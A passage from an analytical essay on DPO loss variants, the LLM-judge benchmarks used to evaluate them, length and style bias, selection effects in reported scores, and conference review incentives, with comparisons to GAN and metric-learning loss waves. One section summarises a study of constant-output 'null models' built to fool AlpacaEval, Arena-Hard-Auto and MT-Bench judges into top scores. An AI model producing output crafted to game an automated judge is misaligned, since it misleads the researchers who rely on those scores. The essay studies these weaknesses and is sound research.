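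Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. It predicts the probability that the judge prefers model *m* to the baseline *b* on prompt *x*:

$$q = \sigma\!\left((\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The first term is the overall difference in quality between the two models. In the second term, ℓ is the length of an answer, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how much length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The third term allows for some prompts being harder than others for the baseline.

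To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probability of winning over all prompts. Suppose that on one prompt the quality and difficulty terms sum to -0.85 and the length term is +0.45. The regression then predicts a 40% chance of winning for the answer as written, and 30% for an answer of the same length as the baseline's.

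After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score under the same two instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, which is still a gap of almost ten points. The score of Mixtral, an open model, varied by less than one point.

The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. A version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places. Two Mistral models, one trained with DPO and the other with KTO, wrote answers about a quarter longer than the baseline's, and each fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues found the largest drops among open models trained on preferences, and they consider this consistent with such models having exploited the length bias.

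### How well the scores match human votes

Both benchmarks' developers checked them against human judgments. For MT-Bench, 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time when there was no tie, and they agreed with one another 81% of the time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with the annotators rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Two DPO variants trained from the same starting model are usually similar in quality, so the judge is least reliable for the comparisons that variant papers make.

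Chatbot Arena provides a larger check. Visitors to this public website ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Across 38 models, the length correction raised AlpacaEval 2's rank correlation with these ratings from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), but Dubois and colleagues knew of no automatic benchmark with a higher correlation.

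A correlation that high is easier to reach when the models differ widely, and scores on AlpacaEval 2's leaderboard ranged from about 2% to 50%. Li, Chiang and colleagues, some of whom had also built MT-Bench, repeated the check on 20 leading models. They also introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult prompts selected from 200,000 queries to Chatbot Arena. Its judge compares each answer twice with one from an older GPT-4, once in each order.

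| Benchmark | Prompts | Price per model | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Pairs of models it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | $10 | 0.913 | 22.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 805 | $10 | 0.908 | 83.2% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500, in both orders | $25 | 0.941 | 87.4% |

The last column gives the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. MT-Bench ranks models in roughly the right order, but it can't reliably distinguish most pairs of leading models, and it is even less likely to detect the difference between two losses.

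Scores can also change a lot with the judge. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for Arena-Hard-Auto, the score of Yi-34B-Chat, an open model, rose from 23.1 to 46.6. Agreement with Chatbot Arena fell from 89.1% to 66.7%, counting only differences between models that a benchmark could establish with confidence.

### Why they suited papers about losses

RainbowPO (Zhao et al.) describes AlpacaEval as "fast, cheap, replicable", a phrase from the benchmark's own documentation. A public leaderboard also let authors compare their results with scores they didn't have to produce themselves.

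Besides their low cost, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench were attractive because preference training can raise their scores far more than scores on knowledge tests, as the Tülu 2 results had shown. An author who wanted to show that a new loss had an effect would naturally choose the tests that preference training affects most.

GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, which most of these papers used for training, and a later version of GPT-4 judged the results. A loss that fits GPT-4's preferences more closely may therefore produce higher scores even if people see no improvement. AlpacaEval's developers acknowledge that judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, but they found this a smaller problem than length.

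The main variant papers made the following claims:

| Method | Main evidence | Claimed gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Small synthetic examples | None on a language benchmark | DPO |
| KTO | GPT-4 as judge, and tests with fixed answers | 13.5 points on GSM8K | DPO |
| ORPO | AlpacaEval, MT-Bench | 1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr |
| SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard-Auto, MT-Bench | Up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard-Auto | DPO |
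| APO | MixEval-Hard, a set of questions with reference answers | 7.65 points, from new data and a new loss together | Starting model |
| RainbowPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 8.0 points | DPO with three passes and further tuning |

The gains are not comparable, because the papers used different tests and starting models, and some did not measure the gain over DPO. ORPO's lead over Zephyr also disappears on MT-Bench, where its best model scored 7.32 and Zephyr scored 7.34. Still, half of the methods in the table relied mainly on judge-based benchmarks. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, observe that papers with little evidence beyond such benchmarks claimed better reasoning, more accurate responses and less harm.

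### What a reward for length can achieve

Before most of the variants were published, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the benefit of RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They grouped the answers from before and after training by length and compared the rewards within each group.

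Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Nearly all of the gain on WebGPT came from a shift towards longer answers, which the reward model scored higher.

In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues removed the reward model and rewarded the language model only for coming close to a target length. A simulated panel of annotators, built from language models, then compared its answers with those of the SFT model:

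| Dataset | Win rate after ordinary PPO | Win rate after PPO with a length reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

So a reward with no information about quality did about as well as one learned from preferences. But the judges' preference for long answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. Those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. Training for length had changed more than length, perhaps by making the answers more descriptive.

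These experiments used PPO, so they don't measure how much of any DPO variant's gain comes from length. They do show that a win rate can rise by several points when the training signal contains no information about answer quality. SimPO and the other losses that correct for length are a reasonable response, and the length-controlled win rate makes it harder to score well just by writing longer answers.

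*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, a 2025 workshop paper, attributes some of the advantage of long answers to their content. It splits the win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information an answer contains. A correction that removes the whole effect of length may therefore also remove some real usefulness.

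### Style, facts and safety

Feuer and colleagues tested whether a judge's overall verdict reflects the qualities that developers care about. They changed the instructions for Arena-Hard-Auto so that the judge also rated each answer on five criteria. Across the models they compared, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style rating, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

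These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. A judge that likes an answer may give it a high rating for style as a consequence, just as a teacher who likes an essay may praise its handwriting. Feuer and colleagues therefore also altered the answers of their top-scoring model and measured how much its score fell:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
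| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A factual error lowered the judge's score far less than an irritating tone did. The changes were not of equal size, since a single wrong fact leaves most of an answer intact while sarcasm affects every sentence. Still, most users would prefer a short, correct answer to a long one with a serious error, but the judge scored the long one higher.

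The same team then compared judge scores with tests that have known answers. It combined 19 existing benchmarks into a collection called SOS-Bench, with separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows how DPO on UltraFeedback changed three SFT models, in points:

| SFT data | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
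| Tülu | +8.1 | -1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | -1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | -1.8 | -2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's score rose each time, by up to 22.8 points, while world knowledge fell slightly. The changes in instruction following were well within the error margins of about 3.5 points. The safety results favour DPO more than the paper's title suggests, because the model whose judge score rose most also gained the most in safety. Three models are too few to establish a relation in either direction.

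Other losses did not remove the trade-off. ORPO did better than DPO in this experiment, but no method improved on the SFT model in every category.

Part of the mismatch comes from human preferences, not the automatic judge. Across eight leading models, scores on LiveBench, a test with fixed answers, had a correlation of only 0.51 with Arena-Hard-Auto scores and only 0.65 with human votes on Chatbot Arena. The judge follows human preferences fairly well, but people also reward qualities that a knowledge test doesn't measure, so their preferences are an incomplete guide to accuracy.

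### A top score for a constant answer

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a score could depart from quality by building "null models", which return the same text for every question. They designed the text to mislead the judge. Their best null model had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for the best model whose result the benchmark's maintainers had verified. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench, where the best scores of real models were 82.6 and 8.96.

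The length correction raised the null model's win rate, which was 76.9% without it. The model's text was short, and the regression compensates for the presumed disadvantage of short answers.

This audit shows that the benchmarks are vulnerable to deliberate attack, but it has little bearing on DPO variants. An ordinary preference dataset doesn't contain the text used in the attack, so a model is unlikely to learn the trick by accident. Zheng, Pang and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and don't accuse anyone of cheating. Biases of length and style are a greater concern for research on losses. Zheng, Pang and colleagues say these biases are unintentional and mostly come from the training data.

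### How the makers defend and repair them

Both benchmarks' creators reported many of these weaknesses themselves. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported that judges favoured the first answer, longer answers and possibly their own. They recommended asking the judge twice with the order reversed and counting a win only if both verdicts agree. Given a reference answer for mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 3 of 20 cases instead of 14. They also advised developers to use MT-Bench alongside tests of knowledge and reasoning, because no single benchmark was sufficient.

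AlpacaEval's documentation recommends the benchmark for quick checks during development and warns against using it for important decisions, such as whether to release a model. It defends the judge by comparing it with people, who are also inconsistent and biased. The first version's GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of annotators 69.2% of the time, while a single annotator agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time. The judge preferred the longer answer 68% of the time, and people did so 64% of the time.

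In the same data, a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time. GPT-4 agreed only seven percentage points more often, so human preferences of this kind are a weak standard for validating a judge.

Dubois and colleagues also tried to prevent manipulation of their length correction. Cutting GPT-4's weaker answers down to a few characters raised its score from 3.7% to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the poor results to length. A further adjustment reduced the score to 12.2%, still above the original 3.7%. They also had three models judge the same five systems, and all three produced the same ranking. Those systems were far apart in quality, which makes agreement easier to achieve.

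### What researchers use in 2026

Both benchmarks are still in use, though AlpacaEval 2 is no longer useful for ranking the strongest models. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page by the company Klu, the last official leaderboard dates from December 27, 2024, and includes no frontier models from 2026. Leading systems had already overtaken the GPT-4 Turbo baseline by October 2024. AlpacaEval 2 can still compare small research models because they score well below that baseline.

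Controlled comparisons of losses give a better idea of current practice than citations do, because a paper can cite a benchmark without relying on it for results. Gorbatovski and colleagues supplemented AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard-Auto with mathematics problems, and Li relied mainly on such problems. Arena-Hard-Auto has thus partly replaced MT-Bench, and researchers now use tests with known answers for some of the evaluation that judges used to do. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper about training better judges, still presents MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as established ways to evaluate models.

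### The best of 24 equal settings

A perfectly unbiased judge would not solve the problem of choosing the best result. On AlpacaEval 2, the standard error of a score was about 0.8 points in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Suppose an author tries a new loss at 24 settings, all exactly as good as DPO, and reports the highest score. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of 24 is on average 1.95 standard errors above the true value:

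$$1.95 \times 0.8 \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

If the author runs DPO only once, DPO's score is correct on average, so the new loss appears 1.6 points better. The new loss also scores higher than DPO 24 times out of 25, since each of the 25 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. It leads by more than 3 points only about one time in 20.

The calculation assumes that the 24 models' errors are independent and that all the settings are equally good. In practice, the models answer the same 805 prompts, so their errors are partly shared. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation falls to about 1.1 points. Random differences between training runs increase the inflation, because the standard error covers only the choice of prompts. The settings also differ in quality, and if one is clearly the best, luck contributes less to the reported score.

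Selecting the best score from many settings could account for ORPO's 1.2-point lead over Zephyr, but not for most of SimPO's 6.4-point lead or RainbowPO's 8.0-point lead. Selection inflates a lead even less when a team also tunes the competing methods. If all 48 settings that Meng and colleagues tried for SimPO were equally good, and so were all 12 for DPO, luck would add 1.8 points to SimPO's best score and 1.3 to DPO's, inflating SimPO's lead by only half a point.

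Poor baseline settings can affect the difference in scores far more than luck does. They accounted for 5.7 points in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, and repeating the evaluation on new prompts would not remove the advantage they give the competing method.

Without any extra evaluation, authors could choose the settings on half of the 805 prompts and report the score on the other half. The standard error would rise from 0.8 to about 1.1 points, but selecting settings that scored well by luck would no longer bias the reported score upwards.

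None of this requires dishonesty. An author who reports the best of 24 runs is doing what most tutorials on tuning recommend, and may not notice that the baseline was run only once. Deliberate gaming would include training on the benchmark's prompts, secretly instructing only one's own model to write in the style the judge scores highest, or hiding runs in which DPO won. To show that this happened, one would need training data, evaluation logs or a failed replication that pointed to such a step. The audits by Singhal, Feuer, Zheng and their colleagues contain no such evidence about any DPO variant.

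## What conference review asks of a paper

Reporting the best of 24 runs helps an author mainly if a higher score makes reviewers more likely to accept the paper. Papers on several of the best-known variants went to three large conferences: NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). At each, volunteer reviewers score every submission, and a more senior researcher called an area chair weighs their reviews. Acceptance matters a great deal in machine learning, where conferences do much of what journals do in other sciences. The explanation by incentives depends on reviewers preferring a new loss with a higher score to a careful finding that DPO was good enough.

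### What the guides tell reviewers

In their written instructions for 2026, NeurIPS and ICML both state that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method" and that insight gained by evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. ICLR tells its reviewers not to reject a paper merely because it falls short of the state of the art, the best result reported on a benchmark.

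A study showing that tuned DPO matches its variants could satisfy all of this. But these broad definitions also allow small modifications. NeurIPS counts a new combination of existing techniques as original if the authors explain the reasoning behind it, and ICML mentions "creative combinations of existing ideas". Many DPO variants fit that description well.

Novelty still affects the scores. ICML's reviewers rate originality from 1 to 4, alongside soundness, presentation and significance, and then choose one of six overall recommendations. ICML lists "well-known results" as one reason to give the lowest recommendation, and a weak accept requires a contribution that others are likely to build on. AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, asked its 2026 reviewers to assess soundness, significance and novelty.

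Reviewers for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) are not allowed to reject a paper because its method is not new enough or because it sets no benchmark record. Under the journal's *Acceptance Criteria*, they judge whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested in the findings. If they are unsure about readers' interest, they should assume it exists. A class report that only re-runs a published experiment would probably fail, but a systematic study of a published method's robustness could pass.

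TMLR also lets authors fix an unsupported claim by scaling it back instead of running more experiments. A team whose loss turned out to match DPO while using less memory could report that result and still publish. The journal awards a certification to reproducibility studies and counted 22 of these in 2024, up from 8 in 2023. That is a small number for a whole field, so having a suitable outlet did not by itself lead to many such studies.

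These guides date from 2026, but reviewers saw most of the variants in 2024 and 2025. The guides show what the organisers want now and cannot establish how reviewers treated earlier papers.

### Why a new loss could pass more easily than a null result

Suppose one team proposes a new loss and reports a three-point gain over DPO, while another tunes DPO and five published losses and finds no reliable difference between them. The first team can show originality by pointing to its new equation. The second team has to persuade reviewers that its finding is an insight, and a reviewer who already suspected that the losses were similar may call it well known.

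Significance raises the same difficulty. A new loss gives readers something to try and cite. A null result gives them a reason to keep using DPO, which saves them effort but leaves them nothing to build on. A null result also needs more data. A single table can make a three-point gain look convincing, but showing that no useful gain exists requires enough runs to rule one out, and Li's five runs per loss were too few.

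Gorbatovski and colleagues write that they introduced their improved versions of ORPO and ASFT for consistent evaluation, not as new standalone methods. Another group could have presented the improved ORPO as a new method by naming it, putting the name in the title and using the same experiments as support. The abstract still claims novelty, calling the distinction between pairwise and pointwise losses "a previously overlooked axis".

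*RainbowPO* both compared DPO variants and proposed a new method. In the abstract, Zhao and colleagues first complain that fair comparisons of the variants are scarce, then say that their own combined loss outperforms the existing ones. Reviewers may have liked the paper better because it included a method that beat the others. But combining the components that helped is also a natural next step, so the paper's form does not show whether Zhao and colleagues were responding to incentives.

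NeurIPS now has a category for negative results, which authors can select when they submit. They must explain the result through deeper analysis, not merely report that an experiment failed. The result must also contradict a widely held belief and change how researchers approach an important question.

A broad comparison of DPO variants could have met these conditions in 2024, when almost every new paper claimed an improvement. Most narrower studies would fail them. Few people would care that one little-used variant doesn't beat DPO, and NeurIPS does not consider such a result significant. A second broad comparison with the same outcome would surprise no one. Yet confidence in a null result comes largely from repetition, and someone choosing among dozens of losses would benefit from knowing which individual claims fail.

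### What reviewers can check in the time they have

Conferences are handling far more papers than they did when the first variants appeared. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and accepted 5,355 of them, or 27.4%. Authors withdrew another 5,042. Paper Copilot's unofficial tally, *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026), lists 19,814 submissions, up 70% from 11,672 in 2025. In that tally, the acceptance rate fell from 31.7% to 27.0%.

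The average review score also fell, from 5.12 to 4.21, but this is poor evidence that the papers got worse. During the discussion period, someone used a flaw in OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, to release the names of many authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and collusion, ICLR reset all scores to their values before the authors had replied, which erased any increases reviewers made after reading the replies. New area chairs took over the submissions and had to judge how each discussion would probably have ended.

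Conferences now recruit reviewers from among the authors, so more submissions do not necessarily mean less time for each one. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each, in an initial reviewing period of about three weeks. Growth may have a larger effect on who does the reviewing. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, write that submissions have grown exponentially while the number of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly. Some reviewers may also delegate their reviews to AI. ICLR ran two detectors on all its reviews and alerted area chairs when both classified a review as entirely machine-written.

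If every ICLR reviewer spent one more hour per paper checking how the baselines were tuned, reviewing would take about 76,000 more hours, or 38 years of full-time work. In that hour, a reviewer could read the appendix and see that a team had tried more settings for its own loss than for DPO, but could rarely train DPO again with other settings to see whether it improved.

A reviewer in 2024 could not have known which beta setting to ask for, because Gorbatovski and colleagues did not report how low DPO's best beta could be until 2025. Reviewers could easily see whether the formula was new, whether the paper included the usual baselines and how large the reported gain was. A hurried reviewer would probably rely on these, which favours a new loss with a high score even if the reviewer has no preference for novelty.

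### How much of the outcome is chance

In 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees to measure how consistent its decisions were. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were repeated. NeurIPS had found a similar level of inconsistency in 2014.

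The two figures are consistent because conferences accept so few papers. If the committees disagree about 23% of submissions, each accepts about 11.5% that the other rejects. Each committee accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so these papers make up nearly half of its list. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would differ on about 37% of papers, so reviewers agree more often than chance would predict. The experiment did not test whether they favour new methods.

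When ICML announced its self-ranking policy, it warned of a cycle in which noisy scores lead authors to submit more borderline work in the hope of a lucky result. If a borderline paper has a 27.4% chance at each conference and the outcomes are independent, three attempts give it a 62% chance of acceptance somewhere. Large comparisons also benefit from repeated attempts, but a team that can produce several small variants with the resources needed for one large comparison gets more chances. Noise therefore favors papers that take fewer resources to produce, even when reviewers rate both kinds equally.

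### Eight papers that conferences accepted

Conferences accepted both new DPO losses and studies of existing ones. For example, *SimPO*, which proposed a new loss, appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024. NeurIPS also accepted *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a comparison by Ivison and colleagues, that year.

ICLR 2025 published *RainbowPO* alongside two papers of very different kinds. *SimPER* (Xiao et al., 2025) presented a loss with no settings to tune and claimed a lead of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) analysed DPO's theory and performance to understand why developers of leading models seldom used it.

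New variants kept appearing after the comparisons. *RePO* (Wu et al., 2025), published at NeurIPS 2025, presented a simplified loss, and *Uni-DPO* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026), accepted at ICLR 2026, presented a method for weighting preference pairs.

| Work | Main contribution | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| *SimPO* | New loss | NeurIPS 2024 |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | Comparison | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Zhao and colleagues (RainbowPO) | Comparison of components, and a new loss | ICLR 2025 |
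| Xiao et al. (SimPER) | New loss | ICLR 2025 |
| Yan and colleagues (3D-Properties) | Analysis of DPO | ICLR 2025 |
| Wu et al. (RePO) | New loss and analysis | NeurIPS 2025 |
| Peng and colleagues (Uni-DPO) | New weighting method | ICLR 2026 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Comparison | ICML 2026 |

RePO shows how small a change can be and still form part of an accepted paper. At the settings used earlier, SimPO pushes a pair's margin up with a strength of 0.75 when the difference per token is 0.10, and 0.25 when it is 1.0. If beta grows without limit while the target difference stays at 0.55, this gradual decline becomes a step, with full strength for every pair below the target and none for any pair above it. RePO uses that step, which removes beta and leaves one setting to tune.

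The result is a hinge loss, a type of loss that SLiC had already applied to preferences. Wu et al. also give a theoretical argument for it and explain how the threshold prevents over-optimisation. They call the method a "simple baseline" that should prompt researchers to rethink how preference training works. A reviewer following the guides could reasonably accept the paper for its analysis even if the formula seemed minor.

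Peng and colleagues write that existing DPO methods typically treat all preference pairs equally, although pairs differ in quality and difficulty. This weakness was already known, and Liu and colleagues had described ten methods that distinguish clear preferences from slight ones. Uni-DPO, the method Peng and colleagues propose, may combine these considerations better.

*SimPO* had stronger evidence than most variants. Its final version reports that training Google's Gemma 2 9B with the SimPO loss moved the model from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where it ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The ranking dates from September 16, 2024, almost four months after the first version of the paper, so the team added this evidence from human votes while the paper was moving towards publication. Because the comparison is with the original Gemma model, it shows that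 preference training with SimPO helped, but not that it helped more than DPO would have.

Eight accepted papers cannot show which kind of work reviewers prefer, because the number of rejected papers of each kind matters just as much, and reviewers can differ in their reasons for a decision. If conferences accepted 40% of papers about new losses and 20% of comparisons, a study would need about 80 submissions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ICML publishes the reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, which could bias such a study. ICLR would be a better source, because its public records include scores for rejected and withdrawn submissions.

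### How long the comparisons took

The comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues took longer to reach a main conference than the new losses did. *SimPO* appeared online as an unreviewed preprint on May 23, 2024, and at NeurIPS later that year. *RePO* appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and at NeurIPS 2025. Gorbatovski and colleagues posted their comparison on February 3, 2025, and presented a version at an ICLR 2025 workshop. ICML scheduled its decisions on the 2026 papers for April 30, 2026, nearly 15 months after the comparison was posted.

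That interval is not evidence of an earlier rejection, since the team posted a revised version in May 2025 and there is always another model or benchmark to add to a broad comparison. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues also reported an empirical study of preference losses, *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*, in November 2024 and were still revising it in January 2026. But some comparisons were published quickly. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* appeared at NeurIPS in its first year, and *RainbowPO* went from a preprint in October 2024 to ICLR 2025.

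A delay in publication can prolong a wave of variants because authors may not have to compare their work with the newest papers. For its 2026 conference, ICLR did not require comparisons with papers that existed only as preprints, or that a peer-reviewed venue had published in the two months before the deadline. A team submitting a new variant in September 2025 could therefore leave out the main conference version of Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison. The rule has a good purpose, since nobody could test a method against every preprint in such a crowded field, but it covers evidence that rival losses make little difference as well as the rival losses themselves.

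### When reviewers object to small changes

ICLR's guide includes two sample reviews from earlier conferences, and one of them recommends rejecting a paper much like a DPO variant. The paper modified temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to correct a supposed weakness. The reviewer objects that the paper never showed that the weakness existed, and that neither theory nor experiments justified the change.

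The reviewer then questions the baselines. One experiment used the same step size for every method, which the reviewer calls "not a valid comparison" because the paper's own method might suit that value better. The reviewer also asks whether the authors tuned a competing method properly, and points out that most of the results were not statistically significant. A reviewer who raised the same objections to a DPO paper would catch an untuned baseline or a lead of one point.

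ICLR chose this review as a good example, so it shows what the organisers hope reviewers will do, not how often they do it. The reviewer in the other sample leans towards acceptance because the paper "could be a significant algorithmic contribution", but asks which of its theorems are new. Both samples concern new algorithms, so the guide has no example of how to review a comparison of old ones.

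Most submissions fail, whatever their subject. Almost three-quarters of the valid submissions to ICLR 2026 were not accepted. Some papers proposing small DPO variants surely received reviews complaining of limited novelty, and adding a theorem or another benchmark would be a natural response. Review may therefore have made the accepted variants look more different from one another than their formulas were.

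### Credit without acceptance

Conference decisions matter less if a paper can earn credit without them. *SimPO*, published at NeurIPS 2024, was available for researchers to read, use and cite for months before the conference took place. By October of that year, Zhao and colleagues had posted work that both took components from SimPO and competed with it.

A named loss can earn citations for years. Paper Digest, a company that ranks papers partly by citations, placed SimPO fifth among all papers from NeurIPS 2024 (*Certificate of Recognition*, 2026). Some of SimPO's citations probably come from papers on later variants, because each new loss needs earlier ones as baselines. A popular variant therefore gains citations as more variants are published, whether or not it beats a well-tuned DPO. Changing the reviewing guide would not remove this reward.

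Most variants cannot have attracted nearly as much attention as SimPO. Their authors probably depended more on acceptance, which can affect whether a student gets a fellowship or their next job.

### Changes to the rules by 2026

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that machine learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would then have a reason to judge a failed replication by the care of its work and the importance of the paper it tests. The track would suit the DPO literature, where a useful paper might retest five published gains with equal tuning and report which remain.

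NeurIPS's category for negative results helps somewhat, but it requires the results to be surprising, which makes it less suitable for routine checks. NeurIPS also has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, with its own reviewing guidelines. A study of whether AlpacaEval 2 can distinguish two similar losses would fit that track better than a paper proposing another loss.

ICML has focused on the number of submissions. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe a new rule against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. Authors who submit several related papers must cite and discuss each one in the others. If they do not, ICML may reject all their submissions without review, including those with other co-authors.

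ICML also asks authors with several submissions to rank them by quality. Area chairs then look more closely at papers whose review scores differ sharply from the authors' own ranking. This could help them notice when a weak paper has received high scores by chance, if authors rank their work honestly.

Neither ICML's rule on thin slicing nor having authors rank their own submissions would have prevented most of the repetition among DPO variants. The rule covers papers with a shared author, and the ranking compares only one author's submissions. Dozens of separate teams could each submit one small change to the same loss without breaking any rule.

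## Other waves of similar methods, and rival explanations

Separate teams have made small changes to a shared formula in other parts of machine learning too. Li compares the DPO result with an earlier result for image generators and suggests that the pattern may hold for families of modified loss functions in general. The earlier waves also help to test the suspected causes, because if a wave arose without a particular cause, that cause isn't necessary.

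### GAN losses

A generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in 2014, trains a generator to produce images and a discriminator to estimate the probability *D* that an image is real. The original paper gave two losses for the generator, log(1 - *D*), called minimax, and -log *D*, called non-saturating. When the discriminator easily identifies a fake and *D* is 0.01, the non-saturating loss gives the generator a gradient about 100 times as large as the minimax loss does. Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) drops the logarithm and uses -*D*, where *D* can be any number, not just a probability.

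Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared these three losses with four others. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each loss on each of four image collections, then trained the best combination 50 more times. All the losses used the same network architecture except BEGAN, which needs a different discriminator. The score was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through an image classifier and measures how far apart the resulting statistics are. Lower is better:

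| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently outperformed the non-saturating one, but their table is less clear-cut and shows that the losses were not interchangeable. WGAN has a lower (better) average than the non-saturating loss on all four datasets, by only 0.1 on MNIST but by 13.7 on CelebA, where repeated runs of the two losses typically varied by 2 to 3 points. WGAN GP was 25 points ahead of the non-saturating loss on CelebA and 13.5 behind it on MNIST.

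One argument for the non-saturating loss is that it is easy to use, since its settings chosen on Fashion-MNIST transferred to other datasets better than WGAN's did. Lucic and colleagues also showed that a worse loss can beat a better one if researchers try more settings for it, so they objected to comparing methods by their best scores. Their experiments took about 6.85 GPU-years, almost four times as much GPU time as Gorbatovski and colleagues used for DPO, though on much older chips.

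They warned that the differences might be greater with larger networks. Later work focused more on the networks themselves. *StudioGAN* (2022), a software library and benchmark that can reproduce 30 GANs, offers seven architectures and 12 regularisation modules but only four adversarial losses. One of its main findings compares two whole systems. StyleGAN2 tended to produce more diverse images than BigGAN, but of lower quality.

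### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search with a photo of a bird returns other birds of the same species. The classic contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls pairs from the same class together and pushes other pairs apart. Many later papers reported more than double its accuracy.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested 13 losses, including one both with and without a special method for selecting training pairs. They tuned each with 50 rounds of automated search on data separate from the test set, then averaged the results of ten training runs. On bird images, a loss from 2006 scored highest, finding a correct nearest match 68.1% of the time. The best losses beat it by 3.7 percentage points on cars and 3.1 on retail products, relative gains of less than 5%.

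Much of the claimed progress came from poor baselines. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores for the classic losses to a 2016 paper that used only a fraction of the available pairs and set one margin about ten times too high. Most later papers copied the scores instead of rerunning the losses. Other papers gave their own method a stronger starting network, and most tuned on the test set.

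CosFace and ArcFace, the losses that scored highest on the car and product datasets, came from face verification. Metric learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons, although nothing about them is specific to faces. One of the field's own losses also had three names: N-Pairs, InfoNCE and NT-Xent.

### Optimisers

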